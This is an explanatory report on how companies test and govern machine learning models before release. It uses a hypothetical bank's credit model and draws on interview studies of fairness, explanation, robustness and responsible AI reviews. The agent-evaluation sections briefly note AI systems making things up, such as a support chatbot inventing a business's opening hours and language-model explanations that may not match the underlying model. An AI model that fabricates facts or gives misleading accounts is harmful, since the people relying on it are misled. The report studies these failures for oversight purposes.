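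Calder could also run the calculation several times and require the same main reasons each time, or change a feature identified as a main reason and require the decision to change. These tests are better, and a computer can run both without input from applicants. The CFA Institute, a professional body for investment managers, notes that no universal benchmark exists for the quality of AI explanations, so a bank that wants a benchmark has to create its own.

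Without a benchmark, an expert usually decides whether the explanation looks right. Bhatt and colleagues found that organisations generally treated these experts' judgement as the standard for a correct explanation. This makes sense for catching obvious mistakes, but it's a risky way to approve a model. An expert may reject a model that has found a real pattern nobody knew about, or accept one that has learned the expert's own prejudices.

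*From Quality Properties to Practice* (2026) describes a guideline and a software tool meant to help companies write better requirements. The researchers timed six practitioners as each wrote three requirements by hand and then three with the tool. Everyone used the tool second, so any gain in speed could be partly due to practice. The study also did not assess whether the requirements were right for a particular industry.

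Better wording may not achieve much anyway. Nahar, Abba Omar and colleagues (2025), in *Policy alone is probably not the solution*, ran two experiments with 194 graduate students, most of whom had some data science experience from jobs, internships or research. The students had to explain a model that checks eye images for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. They spent about eight hours writing a handbook-style account of the system and an explanation of a single patient's result.

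In the first experiment, the researchers randomly gave 124 students different versions of a policy. Some versions had only a one-sentence requirement for clear, plain-language explanations, and others added a detailed list of requirements. Each version also gave one of two purposes, or none. These differences barely affected what the students wrote. Many reported the model's accuracy whether or not their policy required it, and few named the organisation responsible for the system, although every version required it.

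In the second experiment, 70 students received the detailed policy and a grade that depended on following it. They complied more often with almost every requirement, but only 20% stated which personal data the system had used, and 47% explained how to report misuse or harm. The explanations for patients hardly became easier to understand. The researchers judged that 88% required machine learning expertise in the first experiment and 86% in the second. Many students highlighted parts of an eye image without saying what the highlights meant.

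The comparison between the two experiments is imperfect because the second took place in a different semester and specified the readers, whereas students in the first chose their own. Students did not improve at naming the responsible organisation, which was required but not graded. This supports the view that grading caused the other gains. Students also had no designers to help them and no patients to ask, so a company that provided both might get better explanations from the same policy.

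Even so, the first experiment gives companies reason to be wary of letting product teams assess themselves, because students often claimed to have met requirements that they had plainly missed. The better explanations for patients were quite simple. One gave the diagnosis, described what it meant for the patient's sight and advised seeing a specialist urgently. Medical staff who spoke to Nahar and colleagues wanted even less detail than the good examples contained, so a policy that rewards teams for adding information could make their explanations worse.

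### Whether a misleading explanation can still help

SHAP and similar methods are "post-hoc", meaning they explain a model from the outside after it has made its prediction. Critics object that such explanations can misrepresent the model. A data scientist in finance told Hong and colleagues that LIME, which imitates the model with a simpler one around a single case, gave very different results each time. SHAP was more consistent, but the same person added, "I'm not saying that's good enough." Different methods can also disagree about the same prediction, a problem Krishna and colleagues discussed with 25 data scientists in 2022. Data scientists sometimes trust the tools too much as well.

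Practitioners usually say that validators find these explanations helpful for catching errors. At the lenders that used SHAP-style figures in Bhatt and colleagues' study, risk analysts reviewed the figures before launch to see whether the model used the same features a person would. If a credit model relied heavily on the day of the week, the analysts could question it before the lender used it to refuse anyone.

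This reply is partly convincing. A validator can treat a strange explanation as a reason to investigate, then test the model directly, so a false alarm wastes only some time. An applicant has no way to investigate and may simply act on the explanation. But there is little evidence for the benefit. The account of the risk analysts comes from the firm that supplied the explanations, and Bhatt and colleagues do not report how many models the analysts rejected or how many faults they missed. A reassuring explanation could also lead a validator to stop investigating too early.

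Calder could avoid much of the problem by choosing a model simple enough to read directly, like the points table it wants to replace. *Position* (2026) includes a survey of 43 researchers and practitioners, nine of whom used only such models and so did not have to verify that a separate explanation matched the model. But even a points table would be hard to follow if it had 300 rows. Seven of the 14 practitioners in the study by Habiba and colleagues said that making a system more explainable could reduce its accuracy. Evite and colleagues cite research in finance in which some readable models performed nearly as well as complex ones. Calder can test this by training both kinds of model on its own loans and comparing the results. It seems sensible to require that test before anyone argues that the bank needs the complex model.

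*Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (Dhaini, Müller and colleagues, 2025) reports that practitioners who build language-processing systems were dissatisfied with current explanation methods and found them hard to evaluate. Financial institutions are experimenting with language models that turn SHAP values into ordinary sentences for call-centre and compliance staff. This is close to what the doctors and policy researchers interviewed for *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue* (2022) wanted, which was to question a model in conversation. But Evite and colleagues warn that a fluent explanation may not match how the underlying model works. If Calder used a language model to write Maria's letter, a reviewer would have to check the letter against the SHAP values and the SHAP values against the credit model.

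## What engineers do to check robustness before release

Robustness checks are easier to introduce than fairness or explanation checks, which often need someone to argue for them. Engineers already test software before they release it, and many companies have built such tests into their release systems. A machine learning model commonly goes through five steps, starting with stored data and ending with real customers.

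### From stored data to real customers

Engineers first test the model on held-out data, meaning past cases they kept out of its training. Calder Bank could train its loan model on the first seven of its eight years of loans and keep the latest year for the test. That would also show how well the model works on loans from a later year than those it was trained on.

Engineers then try data that differ from the training data and look at the results for particular groups, because an average can hide a serious fault. *The ML Test Score* (2017), a list of tests by Breck, Cai and colleagues at Google, gives the example of a model whose accuracy rises by 1% overall but falls by 50% in one country. It suggests two kinds of limit for each important group. For example, the error rate might have to stay below 5% and change by less than 1% from the previous model's.

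The third step is shadow testing, in which the new model runs beside the old one on live cases. The company records the new model's answers but acts only on the old model's.

Next, the company lets the new model handle a small share of real cases. Software engineers call this a canary release, after the birds miners used to detect gas. *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of Google's handbook on keeping services running, recommends the practice for software in general, because test environments never exactly match real use and some defects always get through.

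Monitoring software compares the new model's behaviour with preset limits. If the model crosses one, the software restores the previous version (a rollback).

Software can stop a launch at any of these steps if somebody has set a limit and connected it to the release system. Breck and colleagues recommend that a program automatically "bless" or "veto" the model before it handles any real traffic. An automatic rollback happens after the model has started handling traffic, so some customers will already have dealt with the faulty model.

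### Calder's limits

Suppose Calder holds back 20,000 loans, 1,000 of which ended in default, and sets the limits below. Its independent validators would review the model separately.

| Step | Limit | Result | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| All held-out loans | Predicted defaults within 10% of the real number | 950 predicted, 1,000 real | The model passes |
| Held-out loans to people with under two years of credit history | The same | 120 predicted, 160 real | Software blocks the release |
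| Shadow test of a retrained model | Approval rate within 5 points of the 70% in earlier tests | 56% | Software blocks the release |
| Release to 5% of applicants, after a repair | Fewer than three system errors in a day's 100 applications | Seven errors on the second day | Software restores the old points table |

The first model's forecast was only 5% too low overall, because it did well on the 18,000 borrowers with longer credit histories. For the 2,000 with shorter histories, it was 25% too low.

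The shadow test found a different fault. The outside supplier's transaction score was missing for a fifth of live applicants. In the training data, the data scientists had replaced missing scores with the average, but the live system replaced them with zero, and the model rejected everyone with a zero. It approved 70% of the remaining four-fifths, or 56% of all applicants. Tests on stored data missed the fault because different code had processed those data.

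The canary release is a weak test for a lender. If system errors normally affect 1% of the 100 daily applications, three or more will occur by chance on about 8% of days, so Calder's limit would cause a false alarm roughly once a fortnight. A higher limit would miss more real faults. The bank also learns little about whether the model lends to the right people, because three or four of the roughly 70 applicants approved each day would eventually default, mostly months later. A rollback would restore the points table within minutes, but Calder would still hold the loans the model had already approved.

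In the meantime, the bank can watch for earlier signs. Engineers at the digital bank Nubank advise monitoring the decisions made using a model, such as the number of loans approved each day, and breaking the figures down by subpopulation.

### What companies report about their own releases

Several companies have published accounts of how they release models. Their own engineers wrote or presented most of them, so the accounts are better evidence of what a release system can do than of how often it stops a release.

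Uber's *Raising the Bar on ML Model Deployment Safety* describes checks that the ride-hailing company's engineers introduced in the first half of 2025. Uber's models run on a shared platform that supports more than 400 uses of machine learning and serves over 15 million predictions a second at peak. Even 1% of that traffic would be 150,000 predictions a second, so chance affects the results of Uber's canary releases much less than it affects Calder's.

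Uber requires tests on past data before release. New versions then start with a small share of traffic, and the platform restores the old version if error rates, response times or processor use cross their limits. The platform can also block a high-risk release until engineers fix the problem. Shadow testing covered more than 75% of Uber's critical online uses, and the company planned to reach 100% in the second half of 2025.

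Uber's engineers also monitor the quality of predictions, but the limits they list for automatic rollback mostly concern whether the system is running properly. A credit model that responded quickly but refused credit to the wrong people might never cross those limits.

Uber also gives each family of models a readiness score with four parts: the share of live models tested on stored data in the past 30 days, the share of releases that went through a shadow test, the share of code with automated tests, and the share of live models with monitoring. A team's score therefore rises when it runs these checks, whatever the results. Uber's *Model Excellence Scores* introduced a separate system that covers the quality of the models themselves.

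Teams can earn full credit for shadow testing by running their own experiments on business measures, such as the share of users who make a purchase. If such an experiment shows customers the new model's results, it lacks the main protection of a shadow test. Uber does not say how many releases its platform has blocked or who can override a block.

Banks describe similar steps in less detail. The UK bank Monzo (2022) reported using shadow tests "extensively" and controlling each model's status through a central registry while staff validated the model. By 2025, Monzo listed credit decisions and fraud among its main uses of machine learning. The software trade publication InfoQ (2025) reported that Monzo's fraud system also lets staff try new rules on past data and in simulations before release. Degiorgi explains in a 2026 conference talk, *From Shadows to Spotlight*, that Swiss Post uses shadow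 tests to validate fraud models and check them against business goals.

The travel site Booking.com relies heavily on A/B tests, in which it randomly gives some customers a new version and compares the results. *150 successful machine learning models*, a blog summary of one of the company's papers (acolyer, 2019), explains that it does this because a model that predicts better does not necessarily improve the business. In a talk reported by InfoQ (2026), a speaker said the company had run 150,000 experiments, fewer than a quarter of them successful. The count goes back to 2005, so it probably covers far more than machine learning. If the company releases only the successful changes, it rejects more than three-quarters of those it tests.

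*The ML Test Score* gives a rare view of testing across many teams, although they all worked at Google, which also builds leading models. Breck and colleagues list 28 tests, seven each for data, models, infrastructure and monitoring. A team gets half a point for running a test by hand and documenting it, and a full point for running it automatically. The final score is the lowest of the four section totals. A team with totals of 5, 4, 6 and 1 would score 1, which Breck and colleagues treat as a warning of possible "serious holes in reliability".

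Interviews with 36 teams found no test that more than 80% of them had adopted. Few teams compared training data with live data, although mismatches between the two had caused problems across many products. That comparison would have caught Calder's missing scores. One team that ran a global service realised during its interview that it had no way to notice poor predictions confined to a single country.

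### Who lets a model move to the next step

Much of the sequence still depends on human judgement. *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (Shankar, Garcia and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 18 engineers responsible for live models, six each at small, medium and large companies. The interviews took place in 2021 and 2022, and 16 of the engineers worked in the United States. The researchers recruited first from their own contacts and then through online communities.

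Ten of the engineers described releasing models in stages. Retraining often ran automatically, but engineers reviewed the results and approved each move to a new stage. Several teams had agreed on a business measure with product managers, analysts or customers, and a change went forward only if that measure improved. One engineer said the product team validated every change to a live model. At these companies, staff outside engineering could in practice stop a launch, but mainly on the grounds that it did not help the business.

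The test data also kept changing. At one small company, three people met every week to review failed predictions, and analysts then collected similar cases for the next test. This helps a team avoid repeating a fault, but it makes scores hard to compare over time. A model that scores 92% this year may be better than one that scored 95% on last year's easier cases.

Choosing the limits that should trigger an alert was harder than measuring performance. An engineer at a cloud computing company said of these limits that "no one knows how to set those predicate values". Cautious limits produced too many alerts, and one engineer estimated that 90% of them needed no immediate action. When the person who had chosen a limit left the company, colleagues struggled to work out what it was for.

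Delayed results made this worse. An engineer at a small finance company had to wait at least two weeks to learn how predictions had turned out, and sometimes never learned. Calder would have to set its limits with even less information.

Engineers also patched faulty models with extra rules, since retraining took longer. At one financial technology firm, a customer support chatbot might make up a business's opening hours, so the team blocked any suggested reply that contained a time. These rules tended to build up, because removing one from a live system could cause new failures.

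### Checking chatbots and agents

Blocking every time of day is crude, but the team had a hard problem. Calder can check a credit model by comparing its forecasts with what borrowers later did, but a chatbot's correct answer can be worded in many ways. An agent, a system in which a language model carries out several steps using other software, can also reach the right result but take a harmful step along the way.

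Companies can have people review a system's outputs, have a second language model grade them, or use a fixed set of test cases with expected answers. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), the first large study of these choices, is based on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of practitioners about 86 systems in live or pilot use. Only 31 respondents answered the survey question about evaluation. Of those, 74% used human review, 52% used a model as a grader, and 42% used rule-based checks. Fifteen of the 20 teams interviewed had no fixed test set and relied instead on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring.

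Many of these human reviews do not determine whether a system launches. In some, staff check an agent's work each time they use it, as when engineers decide whether to carry out a repair it suggests. These checks may catch more mistakes than a single test before release, but they stop only individual actions, and only if staff keep paying attention.

All the interviewed teams that used a model as a grader also used human reviewers. Typically, the grader scored its confidence in each answer, experts reviewed the doubtful ones, and someone checked a random sample of the rest. Suppose Calder tests a loans chatbot on 1,000 questions and it gets 50 wrong. The grader marks 100 answers as doubtful, including 35 of the wrong ones. Staff then check 90 of the other 900 answers and can expect to find one or two of the remaining 15 mistakes. About one time in five, they would find none and might conclude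 that the grader had flagged every mistake.

A fixed test set would let Calder compare one version of the chatbot with the next, but building one takes time. Two of the interviewed teams, one of which automated requests for medical insurance approval, spent months collecting and labelling data. Other teams customised their agents so much for each client that a shared test set made little sense.

Teams also limited what an agent could do without help. Among the 60 systems for which respondents reported the number of steps, 68% took no more than ten before a person intervened. Limiting the number of steps reduces the chance of a mistake. If each step succeeds 98% of the time and failures are independent, an agent will complete ten steps without a mistake 82% of the time, but 30 steps only 55% of the time. Some teams let agents read data but not change anything, or tested the agents' changes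 in an isolated copy of the system first.

Seventeen of the 20 teams used closed models from outside companies, and a newer model could break an agent that had worked well with the old one. At least one team therefore kept older models running beside the new ones. If Calder built its chatbot on a supplier's model, it would need to repeat its tests at every upgrade, even if its own engineers had changed nothing.

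Pan and colleagues often used professional networks to find teams that had already deployed an agent, so their sample probably leaves out many failures. They finished collecting data in November 2025, and the limits on agents may have loosened since. Even Uber, which had a mature release system, was still extending its checks to agents, according to its account of the 2025 changes. It planned to monitor whether agents followed policy and how often they made things up.

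### Testing against deliberate attack

Most of the tests so far look for accidental faults, but people can also try to fool a model. In an evasion attack, someone changes an input to get a different answer. For example, an applicant might move borrowed money through a bank account to raise Calder's transaction score. In a poisoning attack, someone tampers with the training data.

Early interviews found that few organisations were ready for either. For *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020), Microsoft staff interviewed developers and security staff at 28 organisations, most in sensitive fields such as cybersecurity, healthcare and government. Only three of the 25 organisations that gave a clear answer secured their machine learning systems. Elsewhere, the study reports that 25 of the 28 lacked the right tools, apparently by including the three whose answers were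 unclear. Only six were willing to assign staff to the problem. One security analyst, who worried more about fraudulent emails and malware, said that attacks on models looked "futuristic", and another interviewee expected the company's supplier to provide robust systems.

In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) surveyed 139 practitioners, of whom 24 (17%) said that someone had circumvented one of their AI systems. Only five described what the researchers counted as an attack on machine learning, and two of those five doubted that anyone had acted deliberately. In one of the clearer cases, workers who labelled training data felt threatened by automation and either stalled or sabotaged the work.

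In *Security is not my field, I’m a stats guy* (2023), Mink, Kaur and colleagues interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers to find out why teams lacked defences against attacks on machine learning. They recruited the participants on the freelancing site Upwork with an advertisement that did not mention security. Nearly half did not know about such attacks, only one had put a defence in place, and only one reported testing a model for this risk. Freelancers may not know about everything a client's security staff do, so these figures may understate how prepared companies are.

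Responsibility was often unclear. One engineer said, "It's not my problem, actually," and said it belonged to the security programmers. A data science manager in banking had never worked on a project with the security team but trusted it to stop an attack. That trust was misplaced, because a client with ordinary access to a model can sometimes extract information about its training data just by querying it.

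Some teams' tests came close to adversarial testing. One data scientist promised colleagues a treat if they could break a model with any input they liked. This is a good way to find odd cases, but it is unlikely to find the small, calculated changes that a skilled attacker would use.

*Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) examined how time, money and accuracy affect the use of defences, through interviews modelled on those by Kumar and colleagues. The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed in 2025 still put correctness ahead of security, even though 69% of the agents in the survey retrieved confidential data. The teams relied mostly on restrictions such as read-only access for protection. These limit the damage from an attack even if nobody has tested for that attack, but a read-only agent can still leak what it reads.

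### Why reliability tests become gates first

This is partly because engineers are already responsible for reliability. Six of the engineers in the study by Shankar and colleagues described on-call duty, in which one person is responsible for a live model, usually for a week or two. Automatic rollback can save that person a night's work, so they have a strong reason to want it. By contrast, only one of the 21 participants in the study by Mink and colleagues reported a dedicated team to handle attacks on models.

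Yet engineers also neglect reliability tests that are plainly their job. The Google teams were responsible for canary releases and for comparing training data with live data. Many used canary releases, usually because their release software made it easy. One team without such software tried it once and found it so painful that they vowed never to do it again. Few teams compared the data, partly because that test was harder to build. Some also assumed that a larger service they depended on would detect their faults.

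Uber made checks easier by building them into shared software. An earlier account, Uber's *Continuous Integration and Deployment for Machine Learning Online Serving and Models*, describes how engineers noticed that colleagues released models in similar ways and added those patterns, including shadow tests, to the prediction service. Product teams can then use the tests without building them.

Experience of failure probably matters too. Staff soon notice when a model crashes but may never notice an attack. In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, organisations had more protective measures if they had experienced an incident, expected one, or had used machine learning for longer. Their size made no clear difference. The survey cannot show whether the incidents or the protection came first, because better-protected organisations may also detect more incidents.

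A pass mark is also harder to set for defences than for response time. Calder can require an answer within half a second and measure the result, but a model that resists every known attack may still fail against a new one designed around its defences. Some defences also make a model less accurate, and one participant told Mink and colleagues that a bank would not accept lower accuracy because it would lose money.

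Fraud detection is an exception, since Monzo and Swiss Post both test fraud models before release. Fraudsters attack banks constantly, the losses are easy to count, and staff have the job of reducing them. Because all three conditions hold at once, the fraud cases don't show whether making staff responsible for losses matters more than the other two. None of these studies followed a company that made one team responsible for handling attacks while keeping its tools the same, which would be a clearer test.

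A release system that compares loan-default forecasts for people with short and long credit histories could also check fairness by comparing approval rates for men and women, if the bank has the data. The 2017 list by Breck and colleagues includes a test for differences between groups of users. In 2025, Uber still described bias detection and explanation requirements as future additions to its release checks.

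## How responsible AI teams turn an optional review into a required one

A responsible AI team that has no release system of its own to build on has to persuade product teams to accept its checks. The 26 practitioners Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed described how they did this, and their accounts form a rough sequence that begins with informal relationships and, where it succeeds, ends with a review that products must go through before release.

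### From a favour to a rule

Suppose Calder Bank hires Nina as its first responsible AI specialist. The table shows how she might move through the sequence.

| Stage | What happens at Calder | What a product team can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Informal relationships | Nina gets to know the data scientists and learns which models are close to release. | Ignore her |
| Trial with one willing team | The card-fraud team lets her compare its model's errors across age groups. | Stop cooperating after the trial |
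| Reusable measure | She turns the comparison into a short program that works on the bank's other models. | Decline to run it |
| Optional release review | Any team may ask her to test a model before launch. | Not ask, or ignore the result |
| Compulsory release review | The chief risk officer requires the test and adds it to the privacy and security review. | Launch despite a bad result, unless the reviewers have stopping power |

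At first, a responsible AI worker's ability to get a product reviewed depends almost entirely on whom she knows. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on 25 interviews, mostly with people who worked on AI ethics at technology and consulting companies, the smallest of which had about 6,000 employees. One interviewee, whom the paper calls Dave, would find the most influential person on a product team and make sure they attended when he presented his results. Others focused on teams that cared about the subject and sometimes gave up on the rest. Working with willing teams makes a trial review easier to arrange, but the first checks may then go to the teams that need them least.

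A trial can also lead a company to create a responsible AI team. Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019 for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2021), and 11 of them did their responsible AI work as volunteers, outside their official jobs. In several cases, the company set up a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models that were being prepared for release. One interviewee collected screenshots of an algorithm's bad results and sent them to influential colleagues.

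Working relationships don't last long at companies that keep reorganising. An intern told Ali and colleagues that he had three bosses in three months and could not find out which projects his predecessors had already tried. A program that anyone can run is more likely to survive a reorganisation than an understanding between two colleagues. But engineers given such a program want a pass mark. One interviewee who recommended fairness toolkits said that engineers would ask, "What's the threshold? Is it 80%? 85%?" He often had no clear answer, and the law did not provide one either.

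Making an optional review compulsory takes support from senior managers. The practitioners in the study by Ahlawat and colleagues attached their review to reviews the company already required for privacy, security and accessibility (whether disabled people can use a product). As with the earlier proposal to add a fairness checklist to a privacy review, product teams avoid a separate review, and someone already follows up with people who haven't finished.

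Without that support, a specialist may have a good test but no way to get anyone to run it. *Responsible AI Practices*, a literature review by Ruster, lists "power to act" among four common barriers to this work. A former engineer told Ali and colleagues that no vice-president would let the ethics team get in the way of somebody's launch. They also spoke to a director at a large technology company, who said he had never needed to consult its fairness team. He said that a small team could not keep auditing every product, and that launches already went through a review. Academics had publicly criticised his company several times for racial bias in its algorithms. But he was right that a small team could not audit every product, which is a good argument for adding a fairness test to the launch review his staff already had to pass.

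An order from the top can cause its own problems. *It is currently hodgepodge* (Varanasi and Goyal, 2023) drew on interviews with 23 practitioners at ten organisations and found that top-down structures and those built by staff both placed burdens on particular roles. If Calder's chief risk officer requires a fairness test but gives nobody time to run it, the work will fall to whichever data scientist already cares about it.

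The sequence comes from people's recollections, mostly at very large technology companies, and nobody knows how many trials stop at the second stage. A bank might also take a shorter route. Calder's validators already review every credit model before release, so Nina could start by persuading them to add one comparison to their tests. She would need to convince a few colleagues in model risk management instead of dozens of product managers.

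### Why teams accept measuring more readily than fixing

Ahlawat and colleagues asked separately whether new practices took hold in a company and whether they changed its products. The distinction matters because product teams were more willing to let someone measure a problem than to fix it. One interviewee was told to do their best in three months, whatever they found, so the company had set the deadline before anyone knew what needed fixing.

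At Calder, Nina might need a week to find that women's approval rate is 75% of men's. If the data scientists then need five months to collect better data, a three-month limit means the bank launches with a partial repair or none, even though it has a completed fairness review on file.

Measuring a problem takes few resources and doesn't commit anyone to fixing it. A repair may need new data, fresh labels or several weeks of an engineer's time, and the product manager usually controls all of these. Ethics staff told Ali and colleagues that they sometimes had to ask product teams to pay for the work out of project budgets. Teams also feared that a fairer model would be less accurate. Dave often heard this worry but said that his suggestions did not make models worse in practice. That is one person's account of his own work, and, as in the earlier loan example, the effect on accuracy can depend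 on which repair a team chooses.

Late reviews, which are also a problem for the recommender engineers, make repairs even harder. A former employee of a large technology company said nobody was hostile, but teams would tell her, "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch." Several interviewees had better experiences when they joined at the design stage, when changing direction was still easy. Some also described cases where the right answer was not to use AI for the feature at all, which is hard to suggest two weeks before launch.

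External auditors have similar trouble. Ali and colleagues cite a survey by Costanza-Chock and colleagues in which 80% of auditors said they had made recommendations that were not implemented. An auditor would count towards that figure if a company ignored just one recommendation, so it does not measure how much of the advice companies ignored.

Companies can also avoid fixing a problem by asking for more measurement. An intern at a company that made its money from user engagement had to show that its platform led to real-world harm. The evidence had to prove that the company would lose more money by doing nothing than by slowing the platform down, and the company left the product unchanged without that proof. He never saw anyone produce it while he was there, and the company's data systems were not set up to help.

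### When policy and practice come apart

Calder's review was completed but the model did not change, which would be a case of decoupling. Organisational theorists say decoupling happens because organisations adopt formal policies partly to look legitimate to outsiders. Ali and colleagues give the example of a school whose head introduces a policy to improve teaching but rarely visits classrooms to see whether teachers follow it.

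They distinguish two forms. In a gap between policy and practice, staff do not do what the policy requires. Calder's rules might require a fairness review of every credit model, while half the teams never submit one. In a gap between means and ends, staff follow the policy but the policy achieves little. Every team at Calder might submit its model, and Nina might test them all, yet who gets a loan might not change. An auditor who counted completed reviews would notice the missing submissions but not that lending had stayed the same.

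Public pressure may make companies more likely to carry out their policies without making those policies more effective. Ali and colleagues draw on work by the organisational theorists Bromley and Powell, who argue that outsiders now see it as a moral failure when a company ignores its own policy. Outsiders have more trouble seeing whether a policy works, particularly when results are hard to measure, as they are with fairness.

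Decoupling can happen without bad faith. Most of the product staff the ethics workers dealt with were agreeable and said they wanted to help, but the company judged them on targets for launches, revenue and user numbers. Someone once told Dave that it would change everything if a chief executive made fairness one of the company's main targets.

Ruster and Davis (2025) argue in *The Gaps that Never Were* that the idea of a gap between principles and practice is misleading. They say that people who talk about "bridging the gap" assume that principles and practice are separate, that one leads to the other in a straight line, and that neither changes. In their fieldwork with three start-ups, staff developed principles and practices together, and both kept changing. If this is typical, another toolkit for putting principles into practice may address the wrong problem.

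In *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) reach a similar view. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they interviewed 14 people involved in AI systems for combating human trafficking, including developers, researchers and police officers. The interviewees broadly share a commitment to preventing exploitation, so indifference is a poor explanation for their disagreements. Do-Ngoc and Carmel argue that people's professions and institutions influence which problems they recognise as ethical. For example, some systems search escort advertisements for signs of trafficking, but the same features appear in advertisements for consensual sex work. A developer may treat this as a data quality problem, while a support worker may worry that police will target the wrong people.

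Calder's data scientists face a similar choice when they have to decide whether a borrower who paid three months late and then caught up has defaulted. The decision affects who gets a loan, but it looks technical, and a fairness review that starts from the existing definition won't examine it.

This criticism is persuasive for broad principles such as "treat customers fairly", which mean little until somebody applies them to a case, but less so for specific rules. If Calder requires a ratio of at least 0.8 and launches a model at 0.75 without recording a reason, it has broken its policy, however thoughtfully it developed that policy. Three start-ups that were already working on their principles are also weak evidence about a company with 100,000 employees, where the people who write a policy may never meet the engineers who must follow it.

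### What a review is worth, and to whom

Much of the resistance to reviews is financial. Suppose Calder's loan model has a 2% chance of a failure that would cost the bank $5 million in refunds, legal fees and lost customers, an average of $100,000 per launch. A review would halve that chance and save the bank $50,000 on average, but delaying the launch for it would cost $80,000. If a regulator would also fine the bank $5 million for the same failure, the review would save $100,000 on average, which is more than the delay would cost.

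| | No fine | Fine of $5 million |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss without a review | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| Average loss with a review | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| What the review saves | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| Cost of the delay | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| Net result for the bank | Loses $30,000 | Gains $20,000 |
| Net result for a team that bears only the delay | Loses $80,000 | Loses $80,000 |

The fine makes the review worthwhile for the bank but doesn't change the last row. If the delay makes the product team miss its launch target, and the bank's central budget pays for any failure, the team is better off refusing the review in both cases. By the time a failure comes to light, the product manager may have a different job. The review would become worthwhile for the team only if Calder charged it more than 80% of the loss, and few product teams could pay 80% of $10 million.

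The team's experience would also make the review look useless. Over 100 similar launches, the bank would expect two failures without reviews and one with them. Staff would face 100 delays to prevent one failure, and nobody could tell which launch would have failed without a review.

Calder could pay for the delay centrally, move the team's deadline whenever a review overruns, or make the review compulsory. Starting the review earlier might help most. If Nina joined at the design stage and the delay cost only $20,000, the review would save the bank $30,000 on average even without a fine.

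The 2% is the least certain number in this calculation, because nobody at Calder has seen enough failures to know whether the true figure is 1% or 4%. At 4%, the review would save $100,000 without any fine. A product manager and a responsible AI specialist could therefore agree on the arithmetic and still disagree about the review, and whoever controls the timetable will usually get their way.

The calculation also includes only the bank's losses. If the model refuses loans to 500 people who would have repaid, and none complains, the cost to Calder is little more than the interest it would have earned.

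### The arguments that win support

Responsible AI staff mostly try to change colleagues' view of these costs and benefits. A regulatory argument raises the loss colleagues expect from skipping a review. According to Deng and colleagues, practitioners often present the work as a requirement for operating in a regulated market, and this is particularly effective where legal and compliance departments already have influence. Banks are therefore an especially good setting for this argument.

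The legal argument depends on whether managers expect anyone to enforce the law. In the example, the review pays for itself only if more than 60% of failures lead to a fine, so managers who expect a fine after one failure in ten would lose money by agreeing to the review. Rules also change. In April 2026 the CFPB dropped the disparate-impact doctrine, and a team that had justified its fairness test only by that doctrine would have needed a new reason within weeks. And legal arguments leave out harms that the law allows.

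Other staff present their work as quality control. One researcher told Ali and colleagues that she rarely says "fairness" or "ethics" to product teams because the words make people wary. Instead, she says she is there to help them make a better product. This can work well when, for example, a speech recogniser fails to understand some customers, because the company loses those customers if it does nothing.

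Appealing to quality is less helpful when a product works well for the company and badly for somebody else. Calder could build a model that predicts the highest overdraft fee each customer will tolerate, and a more accurate version would be a better product by the bank's own measures. People the bank refuses never become customers, so they hardly appear in its customer satisfaction measures.

Ahlawat and colleagues call the likely result "minimum viable ethics", after "minimum viable product", the software industry's term for the simplest product a company can release. Staff get their work accepted by describing it as compliance or quality, and then struggle to raise concerns that fit neither description.

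In the earlier interviews, practitioners often appealed to their company's reputation. Rakova and colleagues found that companies most often acted because they feared disastrous press coverage. Some practitioners asked in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, found out about a problem. They also argued that it was cheaper to fix a fault before launch than after the public had discovered it.

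The argument about bad press is more persuasive to a well-known bank than to the small supplier that sells it a score. It also covers only problems that journalists could find and would want to write about. It might even discourage testing, because a company that measured a gap and launched anyway looks worse than one that never checked. Deng and colleagues report warnings from several studies that relying on profit and image can turn responsible AI into a branding exercise.

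Customer requests avoid some of these difficulties because a sale is immediately at stake. Deng and colleagues describe two studies in which work on explaining models won support once coworkers could see that customers wanted it. But all of this evidence comes from practitioners' accounts of what persuaded their coworkers. None of these studies tried different arguments on similar teams, which researchers would need to do to find out which argument works best.

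### Whether the work has become more secure

Two interview studies suggest that responsible AI work has become more professional since 2019. In the study by Rakova and colleagues, 11 of the 26 interviewees were volunteers and 14 worked on their own initiatives without a team. Ahlawat and colleagues also interviewed 26 people, of whom only five were volunteers or contractors. The two studies recruited people differently, so much of the change could come from who agreed to take part.

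Vaast's repeat interviews are better evidence on this point because she spoke to the same 26 people both times. The shift they described did not depend on their experience with this work. But they were reporting their perceptions, and by the second round ChatGPT had put AI in the news every day. Deng and colleagues also cite Vaast's study among those in which practitioners worried that their processes were turning into box-ticking.

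The complaint that companies put other AI development ahead of responsible AI work has hardly changed. Deng and colleagues found it in more than 120 papers published from 2019 to 2025. They counted any paper that mentions the problem, so the total reflects how often the complaint comes up, not how serious the problem is at a typical company. The complaint could also persist despite real progress, for example if a company doubled its responsible AI staff but tripled the number of models they had to check in the same year.

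Several large companies have since cut teams they had set up with some publicity. In November 2022, shortly after Elon Musk bought the company, Twitter laid off nearly all of its machine learning ethics team. The team's head, Rumman Chowdhury, had co-written the 2021 study with Rakova. In March 2023, the newsletter Platformer reported that Microsoft had eliminated its ethics and society team, which had already shrunk from about 30 members in 2020 to roughly seven. In November 2023, Meta broke up its responsible AI team and moved most of the members to work on generative AI.

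Microsoft kept a separate Office of Responsible AI, which writes the company's rules. Former members of the smaller team told Platformer that they had shown product staff how to apply those rules. Losing the people who did this work creates an obvious risk of decoupling, where a policy stays in place but engineers don't follow it, although the cuts alone do not prove that any check stopped.

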